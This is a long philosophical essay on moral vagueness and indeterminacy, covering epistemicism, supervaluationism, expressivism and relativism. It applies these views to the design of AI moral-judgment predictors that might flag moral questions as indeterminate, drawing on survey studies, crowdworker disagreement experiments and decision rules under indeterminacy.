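| Epistemicism | There is a precise limit, but nobody can know whether 40 seconds is past it |
| Semantic indecision | "Permissible" could mean several things with different limits, and the way people use the word does not choose between them |
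| Indeterminacy in the world | The meaning of the word is not to blame; it is unsettled whether the act is permissible |

Dougherty adds that these can be combined, with one account for some words and another for others.

Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, argues that a community's use of a vague word fixes a sharp boundary, but that we can't know where it is because tiny changes in use would move it. Suppose the limit is 43 seconds and someone believes this. If a few people had used the word slightly differently, the limit would have been 42 or 44, and the belief would have been false. The belief is therefore true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

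Epistemicism keeps classical logic, but some critics find the moral boundaries it implies implausible. We expect a great moral difference between permissible and impermissible killing, for example, and it is odd if that difference depends on a microscopic change. Others argue that moral facts can't guide action if nobody can know them. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne 2022) defends epistemicism against several recent objections.

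The usual theory of truth on the semantic account is supervaluationism, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. If the acceptable limits for Darryl run from 30 to 60 seconds, "he may look away for 20 seconds" is true and "he may look away for 40 seconds" is neither true nor false. "There is a last permissible second" is true because it is true wherever the line is drawn within that range, even though it is not true of any particular second that it is the last. The second premise of the sorites argument is therefore false, even though there is no second at which we can say it fails.

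### The argument from stable moral terms

Schoenfield argues that moral realists who accept moral vagueness should locate it in the world. Schoenfield first observes that moral words seem to refer to the same thing even when people use them very differently. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons illustrated this with a story about two planets. People on Earth apply "permissible" according to the consequences of acts, while people on Twin Earth apply it according to Kant's categorical imperative. Both groups use the word to guide action and assign praise and blame. If they met, we would expect them to disagree about what is permissible, not to discover that they had been talking about different things.

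Williamson's epistemicism and the simplest semantic account both make the boundary of "wrong" depend on how people use the word. Epistemicism requires that small changes in use move the boundary, while on the semantic account a case is borderline because people have not settled how to apply the word. Dougherty presents Schoenfield's example of why this dependence is a problem. Someone is unsure whether a borderline act would be wrong, and a linguistic anthropologist then reports that, on closer study, the community's conventions do apply the word "wrong" to this act. It would be strange if that report resolved the person's moral problem.

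One could reply that moral words are stable only on a large scale, so the boundary of "permissible" may move slightly with use but never very far. Williams compares this to a stone resting loosely in a hollow, but does not think it helps, because the two-planet story is just as convincing if the planets differ only in how they treat borderline cases.

Another reply is that Schoenfield's anthropologist could never make that discovery. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) argues that the example wrongly assumes linguistic data can resolve moral indeterminacies. If people's use of "wrong" leaves a case open, more research will only confirm that it is open.

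A semantic theorist can also accept that moral words are stable. Sud's semantic account, as Gamester describes it, starts from many precise candidates for what "wrong" picks out, and our use of the word doesn't select any of them. Dougherty outlines one way to add stability, which is to suppose that there are real moral kinds, much as gold is a real chemical kind, and that moral words refer to these kinds even when people misapply the words. If there are several equally good moral kinds with slightly different boundaries, people on both planets can refer to the same group of kinds, and it will be indeterminate which of them they mean. The vagueness is then in the relation between the word and the world, while the world itself is precise.

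The main objection to indeterminacy in the world is that the idea may not make sense. Keil (2013), in *Introduction: Vagueness and Ontology*, lists Bertrand Russell, Michael Dummett, Gareth Evans and David Lewis among those who thought it unintelligible, but notes that a growing minority has defended it. Its defenders include Elizabeth Barnes and Williams, whose theory represents unsettled reality with a set of possible worlds. *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) objects that these worlds are sets of sentences, so a semantic theorist, who attributes indeterminacy to language, could accept everything in the theory.

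Schoenfield's argument is more convincing for "permissible" than for "promise". Promising is a social practice, so a community's conventions could well settle whether words spoken after several drinks count as a promise. The half-promise may therefore be a case of semantic indecision even if Darryl's case is not.

### Gamester's expressivist account

All three accounts assume that moral words are meant to describe something, which expressivists deny. Expressivists explain moral language by the practical attitudes it expresses. For example, "lying is wrong" might express disapproval of lying. On this view, it is not obvious what it would mean for a moral question to be indeterminate, and Baima (2014) argues that expressivists can't account for moral vagueness at all.

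Gamester asks what a person thinks when they think a moral question is indeterminate, and proposes that they think the non-moral facts justify neither verdict, given the correct moral principles. That thought is itself a moral judgment, so Gamester agrees with Dworkin that indeterminacy is a matter for moral argument.

Gamester then proposes a test for when such a judgment is correct. People have views about how to think well about morality, such as that it is better to be informed and consistent, and they can improve their moral outlook by following these views. A verdict is "stable" if no further improvement would lead the person to give it up.

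| Stable verdicts that reasonable people could reach | Status of the question |
|---|---|
| The same one for everybody | Determinate |
| None for anybody | Indeterminate |
| Different ones for different people | Indeterminate |

On the view in the last row, a certain kind of disagreement is sufficient for indeterminacy. Gamester argues that favouring one's own stable verdict over someone else's would be arbitrary unless something were wrong with the other person's outlook, and if that outlook is reasonable, nothing is wrong with it.

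An ordinary poll can't establish disagreement of this kind. People may give the same answer about assisted death a month later, but that doesn't make their answer stable in Gamester's sense, because they may have learned nothing in the meantime. A better experiment would give them relevant facts and the best opposing arguments, then ask again. If the split remained, that would be some evidence, though far from proof, that it would survive further improvement.

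Much also depends on which outlooks count as reasonable, and Gamester leaves that open. If nearly all of them do, indeterminacy may spread to questions that most people think have clear answers. Gamester would then narrow the range of reasonable outlooks. But people who disagree about assisted death might also disagree about whether the other side's outlook is reasonable.

### Faultless disagreement

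Relativism offers another way to understand a split. Perhaps the question has an answer, but the answer depends on the moral standard one applies.

On a crude version, "she did wrong" means "I disapprove of what she did". Someone who condemns the daughter and someone who defends her would then both be telling the truth about themselves, and they would have nothing to argue about. This seems mistaken, since they plainly disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful version, associated with Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane in the debate on "faultless disagreement". On this version, one person accepts the same claim that the other rejects, but whether the claim is true depends on the standard of whoever assesses it.

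| Claim | By a standard that forbids ending a life on request | By a standard that puts the dying man's wishes first |
|---|---|---|
| "She did wrong" | True | False |
| "She did nothing wrong" | False | True |

No cell contains "neither true nor false", so an indeterminacy flag would be incorrect by both standards. But each person is right by their own standard, and this case, unlike the forgotten promise, has no single answer that holds for everyone.

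It is less clear in what sense the disagreement is faultless. Anyone who assesses it has to use some standard, and by that standard one side is wrong. A person who condemns the daughter can grant that her defenders have reasoned well from their own starting point, but not that their conclusion is true.

A relativist still needs indeterminacy, because a single standard can have borderline cases. Everyone in the half-promise poll shares a standard about promises, but that standard does not settle the case.

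### What a vote can show

The same vote is evidence of different things on different views. We assume the voters know all the facts, understand the question and answer carefully.

| View | What an even split suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | The case may lie near a boundary | Which side of the boundary it is on |
| Semantic indecision | People's use of the word may not settle the case | Whether they are divided about the word or about what is right |
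| Indeterminacy in the world | The case is hard to judge | Whether it is hard or unsettled |
| Gamester's expressivism | Reasonable people might never agree | Whether further thought would bring them together |
| Relativism | About half of the people may hold standards that condemn the act | Which standard to adopt |

A vote is most informative on the semantic account, because on that account the way people use a word helps determine what it means. If competent speakers who know exactly what Anna said are evenly divided on whether it was a promise, their division is good evidence that "promise" has no settled application to her words. A similar division over "wrong" is much weaker evidence that "wrong" has no settled application, for the reasons illustrated by the two-planet story.

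Supervaluationism might seem to offer a way of reading indeterminacy directly off the votes, by treating each voter as one acceptable way of making the words precise. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, study the general problem of combining the verdicts of several perspectives into an overall verdict. They prove that supervaluationism is the only method that meets five conditions:

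1. It works for every combination of perspectives, as long as each perspective is complete and consistent.
2. Whatever follows logically from overall truths is also an overall truth.
3. If all perspectives agree about everything, their shared view is the overall view.
4. The overall status of a statement depends only on what the perspectives say about that statement.
5. Every perspective can make a difference to the result.

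Majority rule violates the second condition, as it did with the three annotators whose majority labels implied that Anna had made a binding promise and was allowed to break it. Supervaluationism would count all three statements they disagreed on as neither true nor false. It would still count the rule about binding promises, which all three annotators accept, as true.

List and colleagues link epistemicism to a different method, in which one perspective alone determines the outcome. If one way of drawing the boundary is correct, it doesn't matter how many people favour it.

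The theorem does not determine which perspectives to include, and there is no reason to include every voter. Voters may be ignorant of the facts, biased or careless, whereas supervaluationism is meant to range only over acceptable ways of making the words precise. Supervaluationism also requires unanimity, so a single mistaken click would make an undisputed truth indeterminate. If each of 1,000 voters misclicks with probability 1 in 1,000, at least one of them will do so 63% of the time, so even the question about the puppy would usually come out indeterminate.

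## An explicit flag of indeterminacy

An even vote does not show that a moral question lacks an answer, so a developer who wants a predictor to flag indeterminacy needs some other basis for the flag. The easiest solution would be to use a probability instead of a flag. Many models already output a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 looks like a natural way to express that nothing settles the question.

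### Credences in an indeterminate claim

Let *W* be the claim that it would be wrong for Anna to vote for Fred. In the case of the forgotten promise, *W* is true if she promised and false if she did not. A person with no evidence either way should have a credence of 0.5 in *W* and 0.5 in its denial. This is ordinary uncertainty, so the person can sensibly wonder whether Anna promised, hope that she didn't, and look for a witness.

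In the half-promise case, everyone already knows what Anna said and how much she had drunk. Williams points out that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence seem out of place once we know there is no fact to find. Suppose that *W* really is indeterminate here, which requires that there be no moral exception for borderline promises. The right credence in *W* then depends on which theory of indeterminacy is correct.

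An epistemicist thinks there is a hidden fact about whether Anna's words were a promise, and that our credence should therefore be middling, just as in the case of the forgotten promise. One can also reach this answer without epistemicism. Williams cites Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, who think the future is unsettled in the world itself but that we should still be uncertain in the ordinary way about whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains.

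Other philosophers hold that borderline claims are neither true nor false. Williams argues that on this view we should have no confidence in either *W* or its denial, because we know neither is true. Hartry Field defended a similar rule in 2000, in which our confidence that a claim is indeterminate equals 1 minus the sum of our credences in the claim and its denial. If borderline claims are both true and false, both credences should be 1. If truth comes in degrees, the credence should match the degree of truth, so a half-true claim gets 0.5.

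Supervaluationist views suggest a set of values. Anna's words count as a promise under some acceptable ways of making "promise" precise, but not under others. Cian Dorr and Michael Caie argue that our beliefs about such a case should be indeterminate. We can represent this as a credence of 1 on some of these precise meanings and 0 on the rest. Williams thinks supervaluationists need not go this far, because if beliefs ought to be accurate, it follows only that what we ought to believe about Anna is indeterminate.

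A real model would rarely be certain that a case is indeterminate. Let *t*, *f* and *i* be the probabilities it assigns to *W* being determinately true, determinately false and indeterminate, respectively, so that the three add up to 1. Each cell in the table shows the credence in *W* and then the credence in its denial.

| View | Forgotten promise (*t* = *f* = 0.5, *i* = 0) | Half-promise (*i* = 1) | Half-promise, model less sure (*t* = *f* = 0.2, *i* = 0.6) |
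|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Degrees of truth, with *W* half true | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Neither true nor false | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Both true and false | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Supervaluationist set | {0.5}, {0.5} | {0, 1}, {0, 1} | {0.2, 0.8}, {0.2, 0.8} |

On the first two views, Anna's two cases get the same output. A user who receives 0.5 can't tell whether to look for a witness or to stop looking. On the other three views the outputs differ, but an ordinary classifier can't produce them. A softmax layer makes the probabilities of *W* and its denial add up to 1, which rules out both "0, 0" and "1, 1".

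The simplest remedy is to have the model output *t*, *f* and *i* directly. Each row of the table can then be calculated from these. For example, the credence in *W* is *t* if borderline claims are neither true nor false, and *t* + *i* if they are both. A developer could therefore choose the output format without first choosing a theory of indeterminacy. But the model still needs a source for *i* other than votes on *W*.

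### Surveys about moral facts

Neither Delphi nor the models trained on *SCRUPLES* have an output for *i*, because nobody labelled their training cases as determinate or indeterminate. Researchers could get such labels by asking people whether a moral question has a right answer. Psychologists have asked such questions for about two decades, mainly to find out whether ordinary people are moral realists.

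Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, ran three experiments on how objective people consider their ethical beliefs to be. In one format, participants read a statement, such as that giving a large share of one's income to charity anonymously is morally good, and classified it as true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". Goodwin and Darley counted "true" and "false" as signs that the participant considered the matter objective. According to the philosopher Beebe's summary, people treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones and more objective than statements about convention or taste. But the answers varied considerably between people and between issues.

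"An opinion or attitude" is a poor label for indeterminacy. A person may choose it because the question has no answer, because people disagree about the answer, or because the statement expresses an opinion, as true statements often do.

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to remove such ambiguities. They surveyed 172 people in the United States, recruited online and at a college, and analysed the answers of the 117 who passed their checks for attention and understanding. Participants first learned the difference between a moral judgment and a claim about the nature of morality. They answered several questions about morality in general and about ten particular statements, and explained some of their answers in writing. The survey took 45 minutes on average.

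In one survey, the same participants denied moral facts at rates from 4% to 34%, depending on the question. When they chose among six theories of morality, 34% picked one of the two that deny that moral facts exist. One of these holds that moral statements are meant to state facts but always fail, and the other that they only express feelings or attitudes. When asked what morality most resembles, only 6% chose superstition or exclamations such as "Yeah!", the answers that represented those two theories. When choosing a metaphor for moral facts, 4% picked "illusions".

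The results for particular statements are even less promising as training data. Participants read about two people who disagreed about a statement and could answer that one was right, that both were right, that both were wrong because there are no moral truths, or that neither was right or wrong. The last two answers together made up about 45% of responses to the claim that Martin Luther King was a righteous man, but only about 12% for a claim that early abortion is impermissible. These figures are approximate because the published shares for several statements add up to more than 100%. A flag trained on these answers would be more likely to mark the statement about King as indeterminate than the one about abortion, which is one of the most divisive issues in American politics.

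Participants were not necessarily confused about this, since someone who thinks that moral statements only express attitudes should give the same answer for King and for abortion. But that answer follows from a theory about all moral statements, whereas a flag has to pick out particular questions. Pölzler and Wright offered no answer that meant "this question is unsettled, although others are not". The most popular answer on abortion, "Both people are right" (59%), expresses relativism rather than indeterminacy.

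### What respondents take the question to be

In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2016) argues that four early studies, including Goodwin and Darley's, show that ordinary people take a realist view of some moral issues and an anti-realist view of others. Some philosophers had cited these studies as evidence that ordinary people are realists.

Pölzler and Wright list ten ways in which surveys of this kind can fail to measure what they are supposed to. When asked whether there is a moral fact, respondents may instead report whether they think an act is wrong, how sure they are, or how many others agree. They may also have no settled view about moral facts until a researcher asks for one. In their pilot study, participants' explanations of what they meant by moral truth revealed "serious misunderstandings".

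Their main survey shows how difficult the task is even after instruction. Participants had to sort 14 sentences into moral judgments and claims about morality. On the first attempt, 69% of the online participants sorted them all correctly, but only 35% of the students did. Many corrected their mistakes on a second attempt. The answer options may also have led people towards anti-realism, since four of the six theories were anti-realist and someone choosing at random would have picked one of those two-thirds of the time.

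The results also depend heavily on how researchers interpret the answers. Participants gave realist answers to the questions about particular disagreements only 11% of the time. When Pölzler and Wright recoded the same answers as many earlier studies had done, counting as a realist anyone who said that only one of two people from the same culture was right, the share rose to 40%.

Other researchers changed the scenario and got very different results. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, varied whether an alien in the disagreement could understand a harmful action, and found high rates of objectivism. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014) similarly reports that people's judgments vary considerably with the moral claim and with whether the people who disagree are similar. If a developer used such answers as labels, the scenario's wording could determine which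 cases the model learned to flag.

A developer also cannot borrow labels from the rating tasks that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls "indeterminate". The paper uses that word for ambiguous items and disagreement among raters, not for missing moral facts.

### Calling a borderline case "both" or "neither"

It may be better to ask about the vague word, as experiments on ordinary vague words do, than about moral facts in general. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed people a line-up of men of different heights. Many accepted that a man of middling height was "tall and not tall", and many accepted that he was "neither tall nor not tall".

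Taken literally, "both" fits the view that borderline claims are both true and false, and "neither" fits the view that they are neither true nor false. But people may not mean these answers literally. A man can be tall for a jockey and not tall for a basketball player, so someone who accepts "tall and not tall" may have two standards in mind. Someone who accepts that Anna "promised and didn't promise" may mean that she said the right words but was too drunk for them to count.

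A pollster could use the forgotten promise as a control. In both of Anna's cases, people are evenly divided on whether she may vote for Fred, but the word "promise" itself is in doubt only in the half-promise. Suppose that 40% of people say she "neither promised nor didn't" in the half-promise and 5% say so in the forgotten promise. That difference would be good evidence that people treat the half-promise as a borderline case. If the figures were 40% and 35%, most of those answers would probably mean "I don't know".

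Experiments of this kind could supply decent labels for "promise", but not yet for "wrong", because a developer would still need a moral argument that a borderline promise makes it indeterminate whether Anna may vote for Fred.

### A flag trained on opinions

Even if a developer solved the wording problems and collected reliable answers to the question "Does this moral question have a right answer?", a model trained on them would only predict how people answer that question. Its output should therefore be presented as a verdict distribution, such as "58% of US adults would say that this question has no right answer" (the figure is invented). People can be wrong about this, just as they can be wrong about whether the daughter did wrong, so the prediction would not establish whether the question has a right answer, even if the model were trained on more opinions.

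The circularity goes further, because people seem to judge whether there is a right answer partly by how much agreement they see. Beebe reports that in a later study by Goodwin and Darley (2012), people rated ethical statements as more objective when they perceived more consensus about them. Pölzler and Wright's participants likewise perceived more consensus on the statements they treated as objective.

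A flag trained on such answers would tend to appear whenever people believe the public is divided. Using it would repeat the inference from disagreement to the absence of a fact, which a separate flag was supposed to avoid. The flag could still look very accurate, because it would match what people say.

The flag would also vary with other factors that have little to do with indeterminacy. According to Beebe's summary, people treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good acts, so the flag would appear more often for praise. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) found that younger participants attributed less objectivity to ethical statements than older participants did, so a developer who polled younger people would get more flags.

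The circularity is less of a problem for a word such as "promise", whose meaning depends on use, because speakers' answers are evidence about what the word means. On Schoenfield's view, the meaning of "wrong" does not depend on use.

### Adding facts and discussion

A developer can test which features of a case trigger the flag, whatever data the predictor was trained on. Disagreement that comes from haste, a misread question or a fact that only some people know should shrink when people get the facts and talk to each other. If such a discussion settles a case and the predictor still flags it, the flag was probably tracking only the disagreement rather than indeterminacy.

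Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, ran a four-step experiment that could serve as a model. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. One was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The other, which had official guidelines, was to decide whether a sentence expressed that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place.

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the evidence for each label.
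2. The system formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and the members explained their labels in a chat.
3. After a second round of chat, each member privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
4. The members saw one another's final answers and explained why they thought the case had or had not been resolved.

The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if all members of a group ended with the same label. They analysed 308 groups, about a third of which had only one person on each side because somebody had dropped out.

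Groups were less likely to agree if their members attributed the disagreement to personal taste, differing definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. In the fitted model, the odds of agreement when every member blamed taste were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. The ratio was a little under a quarter for each of the other two reasons.

The workers gave these reasons when they already knew how the discussion had gone, so the reasons may not identify the cases that discussion can't settle. A group that had argued for two rounds may have called the case a matter of taste because it had failed to agree. Groups were no less likely to resolve disagreements about sarcasm than disagreements about the relations between people and places, even though independent workers disagreed more about sarcasm.

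Besides producing agreement, discussion made workers' answers more accurate on 25 of the relation texts, for which there was a correct label. Accuracy did not detectably improve when workers only reread the text, or when they saw how others had voted but could not talk to them. These comparison groups were small, though, with 24 and 26 workers.

A moral version of the experiment would need to pay workers differently. Schaekermann and colleagues promised workers a 50-cent bonus whenever the whole group chose the correct expert answer. Because they had expert answers for only a few cases, they ended up paying every group that agreed on one of the two labels. People who earn money by agreeing may agree even on a borderline case, so a resolved disagreement doesn't prove that the question had an answer.

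A disagreement that survives discussion doesn't prove that the question has no right answer. The disagreement about the forgotten promise would survive any amount of discussion, because nobody has the missing fact. A pollster can deal with this by asking people to imagine that a recording of the party has turned up. Once they are told what is on it, they will all agree about what Anna may do. A recording of the half-promise would contain only what everybody already remembers, so the split would remain. This test separates Anna's two cases, which a credence of 0.5 could not do. But the split over assisted death would also remain, and that question may have a right answer.

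### Improving one option slightly

Hard choices between values need a different test. In the example of the two charities, slightly increasing one donation would decide the choice if the two donations were exactly equal in value, but not if there is no fact about how much one value counts against the other.

To run the test, a pollster would take people who say they can't rank the donations and increase one donation until they can. In the charity example, the arts donation would have to grow from 10 units to more than 18. For someone who considers the options exactly equal, any amount over 10 would be enough. The size of the increase needed therefore indicates how wide the unsettled range is.

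The pollster has to test individuals because the overall vote can give the same result for a different reason. Suppose half of the population firmly believes that a unit of relief is worth 1 unit of art, and the other half that it is worth 3. The first half values the homeless charity's 6 units of relief at 6 units of art and prefers the arts charity. The second half values them at 18 and prefers the homeless charity. Raising the arts donation from 10 to 10.01 changes nobody's mind, so the vote stays at 50–50. Nobody in this population is torn, and one half may be right about the rate.

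A developer also can't run the test on the predictor alone. Two descriptions that differ by a penny are nearly identical as text, so almost any model will give nearly the same forecast for both, whatever the reason for the split.

A person who stays torn after one option is slightly improved may still not be facing an indeterminate question. People may ignore a penny because it is too small to matter to them, so the improvement should be small but noticeable. They may regard the two charities as on a par, in Chang's sense. Or they may be uncertain about a rate that does exist, if, as some theorists hold, a range of credences represents ordinary uncertainty better than an exact credence does.

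The test is of little use in Anna's two cases, because the people polled agree that she must vote for Mary if she promised, however good Fred's policies are. Making his policies slightly better would therefore leave the vote unchanged in both.

### The middle and the ends of a series

A third test uses vague words. For Darryl, the father who looks away from his daughter, the flag should not appear when he looks away for one second or for five minutes, but it should appear somewhere in between. For Anna, a developer could write a series of cases that runs from a solemn promise made while sober to a vague compliment after eight drinks. If the flag appears at either end of a series, something other than vagueness is triggering it, perhaps the mention of a child or of alcohol.

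However, a model that simply flags every split vote would pass this test, because votes are also closest to even in the middle of such a series. The developer needs a control series in which people are divided in the middle even though there is a sharp boundary. For example, people could judge whether a driver broke the speed limit on a road whose limit they don't know. Nearly everyone will say no at 10 miles per hour and yes at 150, and people will be divided in between, but there is an exact limit. If the model flags cases in the middle of this series, its flag doesn't distinguish indeterminacy from ignorance.

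The flag shouldn't switch on abruptly either. If it is off at 29 seconds and on at 30, a single second again separates a case where looking away is permissible from one that no fact settles. The probability *i* can instead rise gradually, which avoids a sudden jump in the output. But the developer still has to decide how quickly it should rise, and the votes do not determine this.

In the case of assisted death, a flag of indeterminacy could pass all these tests and still be false, because one side may be right. People would probably still disagree about the daughter's act after discussion, and a slight change in the father's pain would probably not change their verdicts. Her act might also lie near the middle of a series that runs from ordinary pain relief to killing without consent.

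### False flags and missing flags

An indeterminacy flag means that no fact settles the question, so the flag is wrong when the question has an answer. Suppose a predictor is built in a society evenly divided over slavery. The slaveholders know the facts about slavery, and many would keep their convictions through a long discussion. The poll behind the predictor would very likely have left out the people they enslaved. If the predictor flagged the question as indeterminate, its output would imply that no fact makes what the slaveholders do wrong.

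On Williams's account of blame, if it is indeterminate whether Anna may vote for Fred, anyone who punishes her for doing so takes a side on the unsettled question, and anyone who stays neutral has no grounds for criticising her. Wrongly flagging a case as indeterminate therefore protects people who have done wrong from blame. It may also discourage the arguments through which a society could come to recognise the wrong.

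When a predictor fails to flag a question that really is indeterminate, it may invent an answer. If it outputs "it's wrong" for the half-promise, people may blame Anna for breaking a promise that no fact shows she made. Or she may spend weeks going over the evening in search of an answer that doesn't exist.

The two errors can be combined in a rule. Let *i* be the probability that the question is indeterminate, as before, *C*_F the cost of a false flag and *C*_M the cost of a missing one. Raising the flag has the lower expected cost if

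*i* > *C*_F / (*C*_F + *C*_M).

If a false flag and a missed one are equally bad, the predictor should flag a case when *i*, the probability that the case is indeterminate, exceeds 0.5. If a false flag is nine times as bad as a missed one, *i* has to exceed 0.9.

That is hard to reach when indeterminate questions are uncommon. Suppose that one split case in ten is indeterminate, and that a test picks out 80% of the indeterminate cases and 20% of the others. Out of 100 split cases, it picks out 8 indeterminate ones and 18 that have an answer, so *i* is about 0.31 for each case it picks out. For a case that passes three such tests, *i* rises to 0.88, still short of 0.9. Even that figure depends on the tests making mistakes independently, which they don't, because firm disagreement about a question that has an answer can pass several of them at once.

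These rates are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real ones. To find out how often a test is right, a developer would need a set of moral questions already known to be determinate or indeterminate. Philosophers could agree on some easy cases, such as the puppy and perhaps the half-promise, but not on the ones where people would most want a flag.

The harm done by a missing flag also depends on what the predictor outputs instead. A predictor that can only name one verdict has to give an unfounded answer to every indeterminate question. If it can instead report an even split and withhold its own verdict, the user doesn't learn that there is no answer to look for, but nobody gets blamed because of its output. In that case *C*_M is small, and the predictor should raise the flag very rarely.

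Saying that it is unclear whether a word applies would often be safer than flagging the moral question itself as indeterminate. For the half-promise, a predictor could output "It is unclear whether what Anna said counts as a promise, even though all the facts are known". Evidence about how people use the word "promise" directly supports this statement. Even if the statement is mistaken, it excuses nobody, because it leaves open what Anna ought to do. This approach doesn't work for assisted death, because people disagree about what is right, not about whether a word applies.

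## Acting and advising on a split case

An accurate forecast of a 500–500 vote doesn't settle what to do. The daughter in the assisted death case still has to decide whether to help her father, and an automatic filter still has to publish or block her account of it. The right output depends on who or what will use it, and for which decision.

### Three ways to handle moral disagreement

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how a system should make decisions for people who disagree morally. With other kinds of disagreement, the approach is usually obvious. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, there is a fact to find, and their opinions are evidence about it. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no such fact, and they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either approach, or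 for applying a moral theory with little regard for who thinks what, and each approach needs a different output from the predictor.

| Approach | Role of people's opinions | Output it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a moral theory | Little or none | A verdict that follows from the theory |
| Find a compromise | Each person gets a say | A verdict distribution for the people affected |
| Look for the moral truth | Opinions are evidence | A verdict distribution, plus how reliable and independent the judges are |

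A developer who applies a moral theory hardly needs a predictor trained on votes, but people who disagree about assisted death may well disagree about the theory too. Robinson considers looking for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, or would accept if they did not know their own place in society. Shared principles can remove part of a disagreement, but rarely all of it. Everyone polled about the daughter may agree that her father's request had to be free and informed, and still divide evenly on whether she did the right thing.

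The share of people who call an act wrong doesn't show how many would accept a particular compromise. In Robinson's example, a dispute over compulsory seatbelts, the compromise might be a small fine for not wearing one. To find a similar compromise on assisted death, a predictor would have to forecast how many people could accept each of several policies, such as a waiting period or a second doctor's approval.

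If opinions are evidence of moral truth, an even vote among equally reliable, independent judges cancels out, as we saw earlier. Information about reliability can change this dramatically. Suppose the 500 people who say "wrong" come from a group that judges such cases correctly 52% of the time, and the other 500 from a group that does so 51% of the time. If they all judge independently, the vote multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by

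(0.52/0.48)^500 × (0.49/0.51)^500,

which is nearly 500 million. Swapping the two reliability figures would make the evidence equally strong in the other direction. Nobody can measure moral reliability to within one percentage point, so this approach needs information that developers don't have.

A system that does arrive at credences can choose the act with the highest expected moral value. Robinson describes a couple who may or may not be obliged to give their holiday money to charity. Suppose that keeping the money is worth −100 if they are obliged to give it, and that giving it is worth −5 if they are not, with zero in the other two cases. At a credence of one half that they are obliged, keeping it has an expected value of −50 and giving it −2.5, so they should give it, as they should at any credence above about 5%. The stakes therefore matter far more than the exact credence, which is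 a weakness if the stakes are enormous according to a view that hardly anyone holds. In the assisted death case, both sides think the stakes are very high, and it is unclear how to put them on one scale.

Robinson finds applying a theory the weakest approach, but sees no general reason to prefer either compromise or the search for truth over the other. Robinson recommends choosing the approach with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost. Which approach that is depends on the data. A compromise based on what people's Amazon purchases suggest about their views on healthcare could be much riskier than treating the opinions of moral philosophers as evidence. With better data for the compromise and worse data for the search for truth, the compromise could be less risky.

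Robinson's argument assumes that there are moral facts. If there are none, Robinson suggests, compromise may be the only approach that makes sense. Something similar holds for a single question with no determinate answer, since opinions can't be evidence of an answer that doesn't exist. But even if there is no answer about what Anna objectively ought to do, she still has to vote.

### Averaging over an unsettled promise

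Williams examines what an agent should do when all the facts are in and it is still indeterminate what they ought to do. One option is to treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, as an epistemicist would. Suppose an outcome has value 1 if a vague description fits it and 0 if it doesn't, and the outcome is a borderline case. If we are uncertain about a fact, we can average over the possibilities. With a credence of one half in each, the outcome is worth

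0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

so an act that is certain to produce 0.8 is better.

Williams holds that we should not average when the uncertainty is about value itself. On this view, what an agent ought to do depends on how much objective value they can expect given the facts as they see them. Their doubts about what is objectively valuable don't affect what they ought to do. The borderline outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and the agent can't tell which, so they don't know whether it is worth more than the sure 0.8.

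Williams leans towards treating the vagueness of moral rules as uncertainty about facts, but knows of no compelling argument either way. We know the rule, which suggests that we are ignorant only of a fact about how it applies. But we may know everything about an outcome except its value, and then our ignorance seems to be about value.

This affects the calculation about the couple's holiday money, because their doubt is about morality and Robinson's system averages over it, which Williams rejects. One could reply that Robinson and Williams are answering different questions. Williams separates what an agent morally ought to do from what is rational for someone who wants to be moral but isn't sure what morality demands, and averaging may be a good answer to the second question.

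### Making up one's mind

Suppose Anna's party lets members divide their vote between two candidates. With invented values, her options in the half-promise case might look like this.

| Option | If her words were a promise | If they were not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Mary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vote for Fred | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Divide her vote | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging favours the divided vote. But there may be nothing to average over, because no hidden fact makes either column the correct one.

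*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) illustrates the difference with a man called Alpha, who cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out. Alpha can spend a small sum on a party now, or pay it to make Omega rich.

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else | Average at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Keep the money | +10 | −90 | −40 |

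If the machine has a 50% chance of leaving Alpha unharmed and otherwise replaces him, he should pay. In the other version, the machine changes him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Paying is best on one admissible resolution of the indeterminacy, and keeping the money is best on the other. Williams sees no rule for combining the two resolutions, because no chance process selects between them.

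As Williams applies the resulting rule to morality, a choice is permissible if it is not determinately impermissible. If we take "permissible" to mean "best" in Anna's table, she may vote for Mary or for Fred, but not divide her vote, because dividing it is second best however we resolve the indeterminacy. Averaging, by contrast, recommends dividing it.

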